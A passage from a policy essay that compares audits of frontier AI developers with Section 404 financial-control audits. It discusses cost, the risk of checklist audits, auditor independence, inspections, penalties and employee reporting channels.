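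Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review the company again after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. Parts of this already exist. Desai describes a new product for companies that use AI agents. It combines a standard examination of controls with technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter.

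Another way to keep up is to put evaluators inside the company. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require this and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Like internal auditors, these evaluators would notice problems quickly. But they would also socialize with the people they evaluate and might hope to work for them, so they would probably be less independent than outside evaluators.

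### Cost

The strongest objection to Section 404, its burden on small companies, barely applies to the largest AI developers. At $1,000 an hour, far more than most auditors charge, an 8,000-hour control audit would cost $8 million. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the audit would cost at most about 0.24 percent of that.

The cost objection is stronger for smaller developers. A developer at the bottom of the bill's "large" tier spends about $333 million a year, and the same audit would cost 2.4 percent of that. Its annual revenue might be only $17 million, and the audit would then cost almost half its sales. Small public companies found that much of the audit work does not shrink with the company. Desai also warns that an expensive process would shut out smaller firms.

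For the largest developers, the fees matter less than the other drawbacks. More people would know their secrets, and a release might have to wait for the auditor. Safety researchers who become auditors also stop doing safety research. But the requirement may help large developers if their smaller competitors cannot afford it. CDT has warned of such "regulatory moats," according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

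### Does the model depend on its content?

Brown thinks the comparison with accounting holds despite these differences. He argues that the logic of an audit lies in how a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion relate to each other, whatever the claim is about. Accountants have worked out over decades who may give such an opinion, how much evidence it needs and how to word it. He would keep that structure and focus on developing criteria for judging AI.

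Brown's main example is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission based the method on the international standard for non-financial audits, after lobbying by Brown's firm and others. He reports that the structure worked. But most of the requirements concerned procedures that auditors could readily check, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risks and followed its own policies. Auditors struggled to judge how the platforms' algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any agreed criteria and each audit firm had to write its own.

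The example shows that accountants' rules can be applied to a new subject quickly. It also shows that when the rules are in place before the criteria, auditors check what they know how to check, which is mostly paperwork. Audits of AI developers could likewise establish reliably whether a safety process exists but reveal little about whether it makes the models safer.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports posted by only 18.

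Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, also doubts that finding problems is enough. She told an interviewer that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools," and cited the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* supports her view. It collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86 percent) of the 179 findings that indicated a significant risk.

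Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the true share of ignored findings is probably lower. But outsiders cannot tell which unannounced problems were fixed. Under Section 404, a company at least has to disclose a material weakness again the next year if it still exists.

Brown and CDT disagree less than they seem to, because the structure of accounting can fit, as Brown says, without being enough on its own to protect anyone, as CDT says. The history of Section 404 supports both views, since the same law produced wasteful audits under the 2004 standard and cheaper ones under the standard that replaced it.

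### Designs that would resist the checklist

The most useful change would be to make auditors start from the harm and work backward to the control. PCAOB inspectors saw auditors get better at testing controls but not at choosing the right ones. Before reading the developer's own list of controls, an AI auditor could write down how each of the four events in the definition above might happen there and which control would stop it. The auditor should also rate the severity of each flaw in writing before seeing management's rating, because management's rating swayed the auditors in Earley and colleagues' experiment.

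Auditors should spend much of their time on how senior management runs the company, since only company-wide weaknesses predicted fraud in Donelson and colleagues' study. At an AI developer, this means asking who can overrule a failed test, whether the safety team can delay a release, and what happened the last time it tried. These questions are harder to answer than whether a form has two signatures, so a law should name them.

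In accounting, auditors can do less direct testing of a company's accounts if its controls work well. AI auditors should not reduce their testing of models in the same way, because nobody yet knows how reliable AI safety controls are. A fixed minimum of direct testing and staged incidents would be safer.

Developers should not choose their own auditors. Rice and Weber found that companies paying their auditor more for other services were less likely to report existing weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each developer. An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, gives good reason to think this would work. Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and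 rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI developer and the experiment changed several things at once. The federation's plan also makes the fees optional, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out.

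Inspectors should read the auditors' files, because DeFond and Lennox's results suggest that inspections made control audits more thorough. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict copying, so it should at least require auditors to keep complete working papers in a secure room at the developer's offices for inspectors to read.

An audit finding should come with a deadline for repair. Many small public companies report ineffective controls year after year, so publishing a weakness does not ensure that it gets fixed. The FRONTIER Act gives the largest developers 14 days to respond but lets them decline. A stronger rule would have the auditor return after a fixed period, test the repair and publish the result.

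The penalties also need to favor honesty, which they did not do in the restatements that Rice and colleagues studied. An AI law could reduce the fine for a weakness that a developer finds and reports itself, and raise it for one it should have found. Similarly, American aviation regulators have long waived penalties in most cases for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, so the regulators learn about many near misses.

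Finally, the law should give employees a way to reach the auditor. Employees exposed more of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied than auditors did. The Illinois law protects employees who raise safety concerns, but the FRONTIER Act does not. An auditor whom staff could contact confidentially might have learned about the emails at OpenAI months before the *New York Times* did.
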